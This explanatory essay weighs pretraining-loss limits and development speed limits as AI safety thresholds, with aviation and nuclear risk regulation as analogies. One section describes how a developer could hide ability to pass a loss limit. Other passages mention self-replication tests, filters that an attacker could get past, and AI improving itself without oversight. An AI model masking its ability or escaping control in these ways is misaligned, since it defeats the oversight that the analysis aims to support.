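Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 80%, 10% and 25%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22, 2.30 and 1.39. Their average, the loss, is 1.15, which gives a perplexity of 3.2. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice between about three equally likely options. Half of the loss comes from the token it gave 10%. If a better model gave that token 40% and the others the same as before, its loss would be 0.80 and its perplexity 2.2.

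Small differences in loss add up over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.76 assigns a typical 100-token passage about three million times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

Loss is also predictable. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI staff saying that loss falls regularly with scale and that lower loss brings greater intelligence. A developer could therefore estimate, before an expensive training run, whether the model would cross a limit.

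### OpenAI's proposal of November 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and linked several loss values to new abilities. The perplexities and probabilities below are calculated from his figures, assuming natural logarithms.

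| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in the last range but does not know what they will be, and he warns that developers may not be testing for them today. This is his best argument for a general limit, because developers can set a threshold for a specific threat, such as hacking or weapons, only after somebody has thought of it. The mathematical results came in quick succession once OpenAI switched to the 0.76 model, and he thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. AI would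 also help with safety research, but he doubts that safety research would keep up.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would stop at an agreed loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The proposal has the same structure as a capability threshold. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he named no first limit or date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

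Developers may not have long to settle this. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's data for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower one.

The slower rate mostly reflects the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which alone accounts for 0.08. Over the three or four years before the change, 0.022 a year adds up to between 0.07 and 0.09. The faster rate may not last either. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so it could apply two years of research and a large stock of unused computing power within a few months. Pachocki also attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term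 research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, though he says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up this backlog.

On 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman then proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Developers couldn't set such a limit using loss alone, because language models surpassed people at predicting the next token years ago. They would have to compare models with people on real work, which brings back the difficulties of METR's task suite.

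### Weaknesses that Pachocki concedes

Pachocki lists four weaknesses. The first is that companies are hard to compare, because they train on different data and test on different text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI tests on a fixed snapshot of its own code. The code is private, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it, but outsiders can't check the result. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's AI chief also objected that companies' scores are not directly comparable.

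Companies also split text into tokens differently, which affects the loss per token. Suppose two models give a file the same overall probability, with a total loss of 1,000. If the first model's tokenizer, the program that splits the text, makes 1,250 tokens of the file and the second's makes 1,000, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. This weakness looks fixable. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and every company could run its models on the same private text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily assemble such a dataset.

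A harder problem to fix is that no particular loss corresponds to a task anyone cares about, so a developer can't tell from the loss alone why to stop at 0.70 rather than 0.73. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, remarked after the proposal that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit could still be useful as a precaution, but developers would have to choose it without knowing what harm it would prevent.

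Loss also has a floor above zero, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.30, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of the avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.60, the same step removes 38%. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits could allow more and more progress between one limit and the next.

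Finally, pretraining loss does not account for advances outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do, as OpenAI's models show, but does not lower its loss.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, infers that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

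The finished models have very different time horizons. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-4's at about 4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's at 12 hours, twice as long as GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2's horizon is therefore about 6 hours, or 90 times GPT-4's. These estimates are very noisy, but even if GPT-5.2's true horizon were only 2 hours, it would still be 30 times GPT-4's.

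A limit just below the loss of these two models would have allowed GPT-5.2 but probably blocked GPT-4.5, which scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. Yet GPT-4.5 had disappointed people, and an Epoch analyst quoted in Transformer believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. On this evidence, loss would have been a bad guide to which finished model needed stronger safeguards.

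Part of the similarity could be an artefact. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures do not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.91 for GPT-5.2 would equal about 0.86 on GPT-4's tokenizer. OpenAI could settle the tokenizer question by publishing the loss per character. The test data was also limited.

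Models also improved a lot on another general measure while loss was nearly flat. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looks at the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on this index in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's models sped up similarly a year later, and nostalgebraist suspects the same cause. If so, a limit on pretraining loss would have done little to slow either company.

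A defender of the measure could reply that loss indicates how much ability post-training can bring out, even if nobody has done so yet. GPT-4's base model, the version before post-training, may have had more potential than anyone knew how to use in 2023. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving that model the best current post-training. But if it's true, the limit is harder to set, because developers would have to allow for post-training methods that don't exist yet. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still smarter systems without breaking the limit.

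### Gaming and unused progress

Larsen and colleagues, who write for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considered a simple version of the proposal, in which companies would train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They favour it, though they think other ways of slowing AI would be better.

The first worry is that a developer could game the limit. For example, a developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and because loss is the negative logarithm of probability, its loss would be infinite. Auditors would notice this, but a subtler trick might get past them. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.69 always puts 10% of its probability on a meaningless token. Its loss rises by −ln(0.9), or 0.105, to about 0.80, which is enough to hide most of the improvement since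 GPT-4's successors passed that mark. The developer could then delete the token and restore the model's full ability.

A company might make some of these changes without intending to game the limit, such as training its models to predict several tokens at once or using data that makes them worse at predicting the test text. Larsen and colleagues therefore propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to check for hidden abilities. This requires a lot of access for a measure valued mainly for producing a simple number, but it is still less work than timing people on month-long tasks.

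The other worry is what they call an overhang, meaning progress a company has made but not yet used. Researchers could keep finding better algorithms while the limit holds. In Anthropic's example, algorithms and computing power each improve threefold during a one-year limit, so a company could train with nine times the effective compute as soon as the limit ends. Somebody could also steal the unused algorithms and apply them elsewhere. If gw's account is correct, OpenAI's sharp improvement in 2026 was a milder case of the same thing, after two years when the company had no limit but could not make larger pretraining runs work.

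Larsen and colleagues reply that the delay would still provide extra time, and that an overhang makes matters worse only if the harm from the later burst outweighs the benefit of that time. They would also limit research on pretraining algorithms. This would reduce the overhang but be much harder to enforce, because an auditor can measure a model's loss but can't easily tell what a researcher has discovered and kept secret.

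### Anthropic's reply and a limit on speed

Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time, and welcomed shared measures for slowing development. He called loss "an excellent research tool" for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which other measures would have to make up for. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

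Anthropic is mainly trying to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, which a limit on loss restricts only indirectly. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three more direct measures: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. None of them measures a model's general ability, so they would complement loss rather than replace it.

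Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed limiting the speed of AI development instead. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, his essay of 30 November calls for a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days, with exemptions for work on alignment, security and safety. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026) describes the legal proposal more broadly, as a compulsory pause between generations of AI.

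The effect of waiting depends on how much faster the new model makes research. Suppose the next generation needs 180 days of research at the pace the old model allows. Researchers continue at that pace during the wait and speed up afterwards:

total days = wait + (180 − wait) ÷ speedup

| Wait | Days if the new model doubles the pace | Days if it makes research 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 18 |
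| 14 days | 97 | 31 |
| 60 days | 120 | 72 |
| 90 days | 135 | 99 |

The 14-day rule delays progress by only a week if the new model doubles the pace of research. The longer waits make much more difference if AI speeds up research tenfold, which is when people would most need the time. This is an advantage over a fixed loss limit, which restricts slow and fast progress equally. The calculation leaves out the training run, which can take several months.

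But a speed limit sets no maximum level of ability, so a developer that respected every wait could still reach a dangerous model, just later. The model would also exist during the wait, so someone could steal it, or the company could use it secretly. Larsen and colleagues make a similar point about delayed release, which leaves a stock of unused ability.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't see whether Anthropic keeps its promises. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The company has delayed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, but nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. Smaller research projects continue in the meantime, according to UA.News, so some of the delay may turn into an overhang.

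Amodei's other proposals for the law include independent assessors with the same access as employees. These assessors would help with either kind of limit. An assessor could check the loss of a company's base model on a shared text in an afternoon, but would need continuous access to records to find out which model helped with which experiment. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents his five legislative proposals as a minimum, so a law could combine a speed limit with a limit on loss.

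### Persuasion and self-replication

A general loss limit does not show whether a particular model is persuasive. OpenAI measures loss on code, which contains very little persuasion. Even on more varied text, a rare skill would have little effect on the overall loss. Suppose 1% of the tokens depend on understanding what will change someone's mind, and a new model raises the typical probability it gives them from 10% to 50%. The loss on those tokens falls by 1.61, but the overall loss falls by only 0.016, about a tenth of the difference between GPT-4 and the 0.76 model.

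A developer could separately measure loss on persuasive conversations. This would show how well the model predicts what a skilled fraudster writes next, which is closer to the threat than overall loss is, but not whether anyone would hand over money. OpenAI's persuasion tests also leave the value of pretraining unclear, since GPT-4.5, the company's largest pretraining effort at the time, led on one measure and deep research, a reasoning agent, led on another.

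Pretraining loss also doesn't measure anything outside the model, such as the trusted channel that mattered so much in the hypothetical referendum. Persuasion would therefore still need its own threshold and its own monitoring after release.

Pretraining loss may be more closely connected to self-replication ability, because the task depends heavily on code and general problem-solving. In Palisade Research's experiment, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 sometimes did. Mowshowitz dates the recovery in OpenAI's pretraining to GPT-5.3, which came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. A limit on loss might therefore have given some warning. But the comparison involves only three models, and OpenAI also changed its post-training. Researchers could test the link properly on models with published weights, because they can measure those models' loss on any text and run the same replication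 test on each.

Even if pretraining loss strongly predicted dangerous abilities, a developer would not know from the loss which safeguard to build, since self-replication calls mainly for better protection of weights and persuasion for monitoring. Stopping training at an agreed loss would delay both dangers, along with useful abilities that need no special safeguards.

Loss is more useful for deciding when to test. A developer could repeat its persuasion and replication tests whenever loss fell by, say, 0.02, which would mean about every seven weeks at the 2026 rate. It would also have to repeat them after any major change in post-training.

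## How aircraft certification ties failure rates to severity

The limits in aircraft certification start from a specific harm, unlike limits on pretraining loss. Regulators assess how bad a particular failure would be and use that to set how often it may happen.

In the US, section 25.1309 of the federal regulations covers most equipment and systems on large aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs, explains one accepted way to comply. The manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail, works out how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people on it, and puts the failure into one of five classes.

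The last column below applies the limits to an invented fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 100,000 hours before retirement.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour | Expected failures over the fleet's life, per type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
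| Major | Much more work for the pilots, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Hazardous | Pilots too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 |

The FAA also defines the classes in words. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen during the whole life of all aircraft of that type. The numerical limits are approximate, and for the two worst classes the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the limit.

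### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators developed the figure from their work on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

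1 in 1 million × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion

The regulators made the last assumption for convenience, because adding up the probabilities of every hazard on an aircraft had proved impractical. If an aircraft had 300 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, their total probability would be three times what the regulators intended. Even 100 such failures would cause about ten crashes in the invented fleet.

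The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and still uses its numbers. The agency says they are not targets for the accident rate, and justifies them by the acceptable safety record of aircraft designed this way. That record supports the one-in-a-billion figure better than the original derivation does.

Nobody can confirm such a low rate by watching aircraft fly. To be 95% confident of it, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without the failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft about 1,000 years. Manufacturers therefore calculate the rate from how often individual parts fail. If two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours.

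This works only if the failures are independent and somebody notices the first one. If one part can stay broken for 1,000 hours without anyone knowing, there is up to a 1% chance that it has already failed when the other fails. The combined rate could then reach one in 10 million, 100 times the limit for catastrophic failures.

Because of such uncertainties, the FAA does not accept the number alone. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, almost regardless of how unlikely it is. If a manufacturer can't show that two failures are independent, the FAA counts them as one.

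### How Boeing classed MCAS

A failure's severity class determines both its allowed probability and whether the system needs a backup, so misclassifying a failure undermines the rest of the analysis. Boeing made this mistake with the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017.

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to bring the nose down. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, describes the system in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS acted when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and a sensor measured too high an angle of attack. Pilots could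 reverse the movement with switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. One broken sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure, even if the system moved the stabiliser as far as it could. The permitted rate of major failures is 10,000 times that of catastrophic ones. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance in force at the time, a single failure should not prevent a safe flight and landing. But Boeing judged a second sensor unnecessary because it concluded that the pilots would keep control. Boeing had been more cautious on a US Air Force tanker, where MCAS used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation.

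The class depended on four assumptions about pilots:

- They would readily recognise the problem and could counteract it with the normal controls.
- This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately use the trim controls, which adjust the stabiliser, to relieve the force on the control column.
- They would follow the memorised procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself.

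Boeing took these assumptions from FAA guidance and used them for all its models. FAA guidance also assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and complete the procedure within four seconds, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on pilot error. If pilots can recognise a warning and responding doesn't take too much work, analysts assume the response will succeed. This can hide a great deal of risk. Suppose a false activation happens once in a million hours, well within the limit for a major failure. If every crew copes, it causes no crashes. If one crew in 100 doesn't, it causes a crash every 100 million hours, which is ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

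Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate the broken sensor. On a real flight, the broken sensor would also have set off airspeed and altitude alerts and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The test pilots therefore had a much easier problem to diagnose than airline crews would.

In a November 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing cited the result in internal documents but never gave it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to. The result showed that a delay of a few seconds could turn a major failure into a catastrophic one, though one test doesn't show how often airline pilots would respond that slowly.

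### More power in the same class

MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds in conditions unusual for an airliner. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing reassessed the failure's severity class by having pilots try the new version in a simulator, and concluded that the failure was still major. But the safety analysis that the NTSB reviewed left out the other alerts that a broken sensor would cause. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, found that Boeing had also not updated the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension to low speeds.

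Boeing staff had noticed both main weaknesses. In December 2015, an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In June 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS was working against his attempts to trim the aircraft. A review meeting that month concluded that Boeing didn't need to redesign MCAS to handle false sensor readings or do more flight tests.

On the day Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove the system from the pilots' manual. An FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it. The system's severity class now depended on the quick reactions of pilots who had not heard of it.

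Boeing replies that it told the FAA and foreign regulators many times about MCAS's wider operating range, and that FAA staff observed the new version during test flights. The committee accepts that some communications included the change, but says Boeing did not emphasise MCAS. Both accounts can be true, because FAA staff could have known that MCAS now worked at low speed without anyone asking whether its severity class was still right.

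### Three crews with the same fault

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few of these, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and landed safely.

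The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also appear to have used those switches on 10 March 2019, but their aircraft was already badly out of trim. Flight data suggest that the motor was later reconnected, and MCAS made another nose-down movement shortly before the crash. All 157 people on board died.

The NTSB concluded that the three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, attributed the mismatch partly to the many alarms the crews faced at once.

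The failure rate may have been within the limit. A major failure is allowed once in 100,000 flight hours, so three false activations would be acceptable in a fleet that had flown 300,000 hours, which 100 aircraft can do in about a year. The FAA's draft review after the first crash found gaps in the information from Boeing but no "noncompliances". If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the design would have been unacceptable before the first flight, because one sensor could cause the failure.

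### What the investigators found at the FAA

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, whose authorised employees made decisions on the regulator's behalf. The FAA at first kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated both approvals to Boeing in the last few months before certification.

Notes from 2013 show Boeing employees agreeing to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might lead to "greater certification and training impact". The FAA wrote 88 issue papers about features of the MAX but none specifically about MCAS. The international panel believed that the FAA would have required one if its engineers had known the details, and that the paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose.

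The panel also found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on pilot reaction times. This seems the most serious finding for the rule itself, because even a manufacturer that disclosed everything could have followed the guidance and assigned a failure to the wrong severity class.

One party's staff wrote the House report, and it is much harsher about motives than the technical investigations. For example, it accuses the FAA of "regulatory capture". But the NTSB and the international panel support its main conclusions about MCAS. The committee also argues, fairly, that a system that could approve this aircraft under its own rules needed repair.

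### What changed after the crashes

In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress instructed the FAA to place more emphasis on clearly documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them. The FAA did this in its 2024 guidance. If a safety analysis relies on the crew taking action, the manufacturer should now check that the warning will always appear, and that the crew will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act in time. If they can't, the manufacturer has to change the system or the task.

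According to Aerospace America, the NTSB had wanted manufacturers to test how pilots respond to all the alerts that could appear together. In its guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to account for the complexity of the situation and says that complex cases may need simulator or flight tests, which leaves more to judgement than the NTSB wanted.

The guidance also says that any change to an approved aircraft calls for at least an assessment of its effect on the existing safety analysis. This only partly addresses the problem of March 2016, because the assessment may simply conclude that the old analysis still applies, which is roughly what Boeing concluded about the class of MCAS.

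The formal rule that came with the guidance, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), deals mostly with older problems. It limits the risk from pairs of failures in which one could go undetected for more than one flight. It also applies more consistent criteria across aircraft systems, so that hazards are less likely to be left uncovered by separate requirements. Aviation Week's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns* (2024) traces the rule to three earlier accident investigations. The NTSB recommendations it addresses date from 1999 to 2014, and the working group that proposed the common criteria finished in 2010.

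The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (April 2024), a separate rule, requires more companies, including holders of production certificates, to have a formal system for managing safety. Such a system could help a company act on warnings like those from Boeing's engineers, although it doesn't guarantee that managers will listen.

### Applying this to AI

A numerical limit protects people only if someone redoes the classification when the product changes, checking the assumptions behind it as well as the result. Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented fraud model, gives it a voice and a memory of earlier conversations after release. Its weights and old test score stay the same, but victims may now trust it for longer. The developer should re-estimate every step of the threat model. Recording in advance which assumptions the threshold depends on would help staff know which changes require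 a new assessment.

The probabilities would be much harder to copy. Aircraft engineers know many of the ways a valve or sensor can fail and have records of how often it does. AI developers are still discovering what their models can do and have no comparable records. The FAA has used the same numbers for over 40 years, while METR's task suite lasted about 13 months before models became too capable for it to measure.

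The FAA's guidance also leaves sabotage out of the external events that manufacturers have to consider, whereas deliberate misuse is central to most AI threat models. If two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests and fail independently, together they miss one in 10,000. But an attacker who finds a prompt that gets past the first may well get past the second too, so multiplying the two rates could badly understate the risk.

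The FAA can also refuse to approve an aircraft, while most AI companies judge their own models against their own thresholds. A separate regulator is an advantage, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows that much of this advantage is lost when the regulator relies on the company to point out what is new in a design.

AI developers could more easily copy what the FAA does when it can't calculate a probability. It exempts escape slides and emergency lighting from the probability limits because evacuations vary too much, and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it relies on the development process, which must be stricter where a failure would be worse. A developer could similarly require more outside review and stronger safeguards for a model that might help cause mass deaths than for one that might increase petty fraud,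 without claiming to know the probability of either.

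## How nuclear regulators use coloured risk bands

Aviation regulators apply their probability limits mainly before an aircraft enters service. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, also grades every reactor each quarter for as long as it runs. It uses four colours, each tied to a response. Some of the boundaries between colours are based on a general goal for limiting how much a reactor adds to people's risk of dying.

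### From deaths to core damage

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry urged the agency to explain its reactor safety objectives. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* reports that the agency adopted two qualitative goals in 1986. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to people's life and health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways of generating electricity.

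The NRC then quantified the goals. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death in a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. An industry method for advanced reactors converts these objectives into annual risks of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

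These figures are hard to use at a particular plant, because they depend on the weather, on how many people live nearby and on how fast they can leave. The NRC therefore moved back along the accident sequence. First the cooling fails and the fuel overheats, which is core damage. Radioactive material then escapes in quantity only if the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, also fails or something bypasses it. The NRC took 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as its benchmark for core damage, and its advisory committee recommended at most a 1 in 10 chance of a large release after core damage:

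1 in 10,000 × 1 in 10 = 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year

That equals the NRC's current guideline for a large early release, meaning one that happens before people nearby can evacuate. If all 95 US reactors were exactly at the core-damage benchmark, the country would expect one core-damage accident about every 105 years.

The 1986 policy also proposed a much stricter guideline, 1 in a million for a "large release", without defining "large". NRC staff tried for years to define the term. In 1993, they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop. It never revised the policy, so the 1986 text still contains the guideline the staff gave up on and lacks the core-damage benchmark they use.

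The NRC uses the goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough, not as licensing standards for individual plants. The goals cover only health. NRC staff pointed out in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how much harm contaminated land can do, and they raised economic damage again after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The Commission decided that economic damage should not have the same regulatory status as health. An accident that forced people to abandon a town for decades could therefore meet both objectives if everyone evacuated in time. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has a similar gap, since it leaves out a stolen election.

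### Where the colours change

The NRC adopted its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000. The process divides safety into seven "cornerstones": events that could start an accident, systems that limit one, physical barriers, emergency preparedness, radiation safety for the public, radiation safety for workers, and security. The plant's owner reports performance indicators for most of these every quarter. NRC inspectors add their own findings, and each indicator and finding gets a colour.

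| Colour | Significance of a finding | Added core-damage frequency per year | Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Close to normal | Up to 3 |
| White | Low to moderate | Up to 1 in 100,000 | More than 3 |
| Yellow | Substantial | Up to 1 in 10,000 | More than 6 |
| Red | High | More than 1 in 10,000 | More than 25 |

The last column counts "scrams", in which operators or automatic systems suddenly shut down a running reactor. The period of 7,000 hours is a year of operation at 80% capacity:

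indicator = scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 ÷ hours of operation

A reactor that ran for 8,000 hours with three scrams scores 2.6, which is in the green band. A fourth scram would raise the score to 3.5, which is in the white band. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* charts this score for Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, which had its fourth scram in 2016.

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains how the agency chose these limits. For the line between green and white, the agency took the worst value each plant had recorded and chose a limit that about 95% of plants had stayed within, so the line marks unusual performance regardless of how dangerous it is. For the other two lines, analysts increased the number of scrams in computer models of real plants until the yearly chance of core damage rose by 1 in 100,000 and then by 1 in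 10,000. The smaller increase is also the most the NRC would accept from a permanent change to a plant.

The red band starts at 25 scrams, roughly one every 12 days of operation, because an ordinary scram adds little risk. Somebody would surely have intervened long before a plant reached that number. Other indicators have no red band because the NRC could not connect them to risk data.

Some limits have a weaker basis. In emergency drills, staff must correctly classify the accident, notify the authorities and recommend protective action. The indicator turns white if their success rate falls below 90%. To set this limit, the NRC started from an average of 96% and subtracted a "standard deviation" of 9.7 points, which it calculated as the square root of the average. It admitted this was not rigorous. With about 120 drill results over two years, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of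 about 1.8 points, so a plant could get noticeably worse and stay green.

The NRC also had to consider how owners would respond to being measured. Some in the industry warned that counting manual scrams could make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should. The NRC tested a replacement for six months but kept the old indicator, because the new one would probably have missed some scrams. An owner could also have coached one good team and used it for drills every year, so the NRC added a second indicator, which requires at least 80% of key emergency staff to have taken part in drills.

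### One finding, from a failed pump to an inspection

Suppose a backup cooling pump at an invented reactor, Heron Point, fails to start in a twice-yearly test. Inspectors discover that a mechanic fitted the wrong seal six months earlier. As Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains, an observation becomes an "issue of concern" if its possible effect on safety or security warrants a closer look. Inspectors then decide whether there was a performance deficiency, a shortcoming in how the owner runs the plant. Here there was, so they estimate how much risk it added:

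added frequency = events per year that need the pump × added chance of core damage × share of the year without the pump

An event that needs the pump happens once in 50 years. Such an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of damaging the core if the pump works, and a 1 in 500 chance if it doesn't. With the fault present for half a year, the added frequency of core damage is 0.02 × 0.0019 × 0.5, or about 1 in 53,000 a year, which is yellow. If the owner had found the fault after a month, the figure would have been about 1 in 316,000, and the finding would have been white at worst.

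The colour then feeds into the action matrix, a table that sorts reactors into columns. The version below applied until May 2026. A "degraded cornerstone" has one yellow input or three white inputs (indicators or findings).

| Column | What puts a reactor there | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Everything green | Routine inspections; the owner fixes problems itself |
| 2. Regulatory response | A white input, but no degraded cornerstone | Extra inspection by the NRC's regional office |
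| 3. Degraded performance | One degraded cornerstone | Deeper inspection by the regional office |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | Several degraded cornerstones, one that stays degraded too long, or a red input | Attention from NRC headquarters and a special inspection plan |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC judges overall performance unacceptable | The strongest measures, such as an order to shut down |

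Heron Point's yellow finding puts it in column 3, so the NRC writes to the owner, meets its managers and sends inspectors to check that the owner has understood the cause and fixed it. The rule about three white inputs also makes sense numerically, because three findings just under 1 in 100,000 together add almost 3 in 100,000, which is well into the yellow band.

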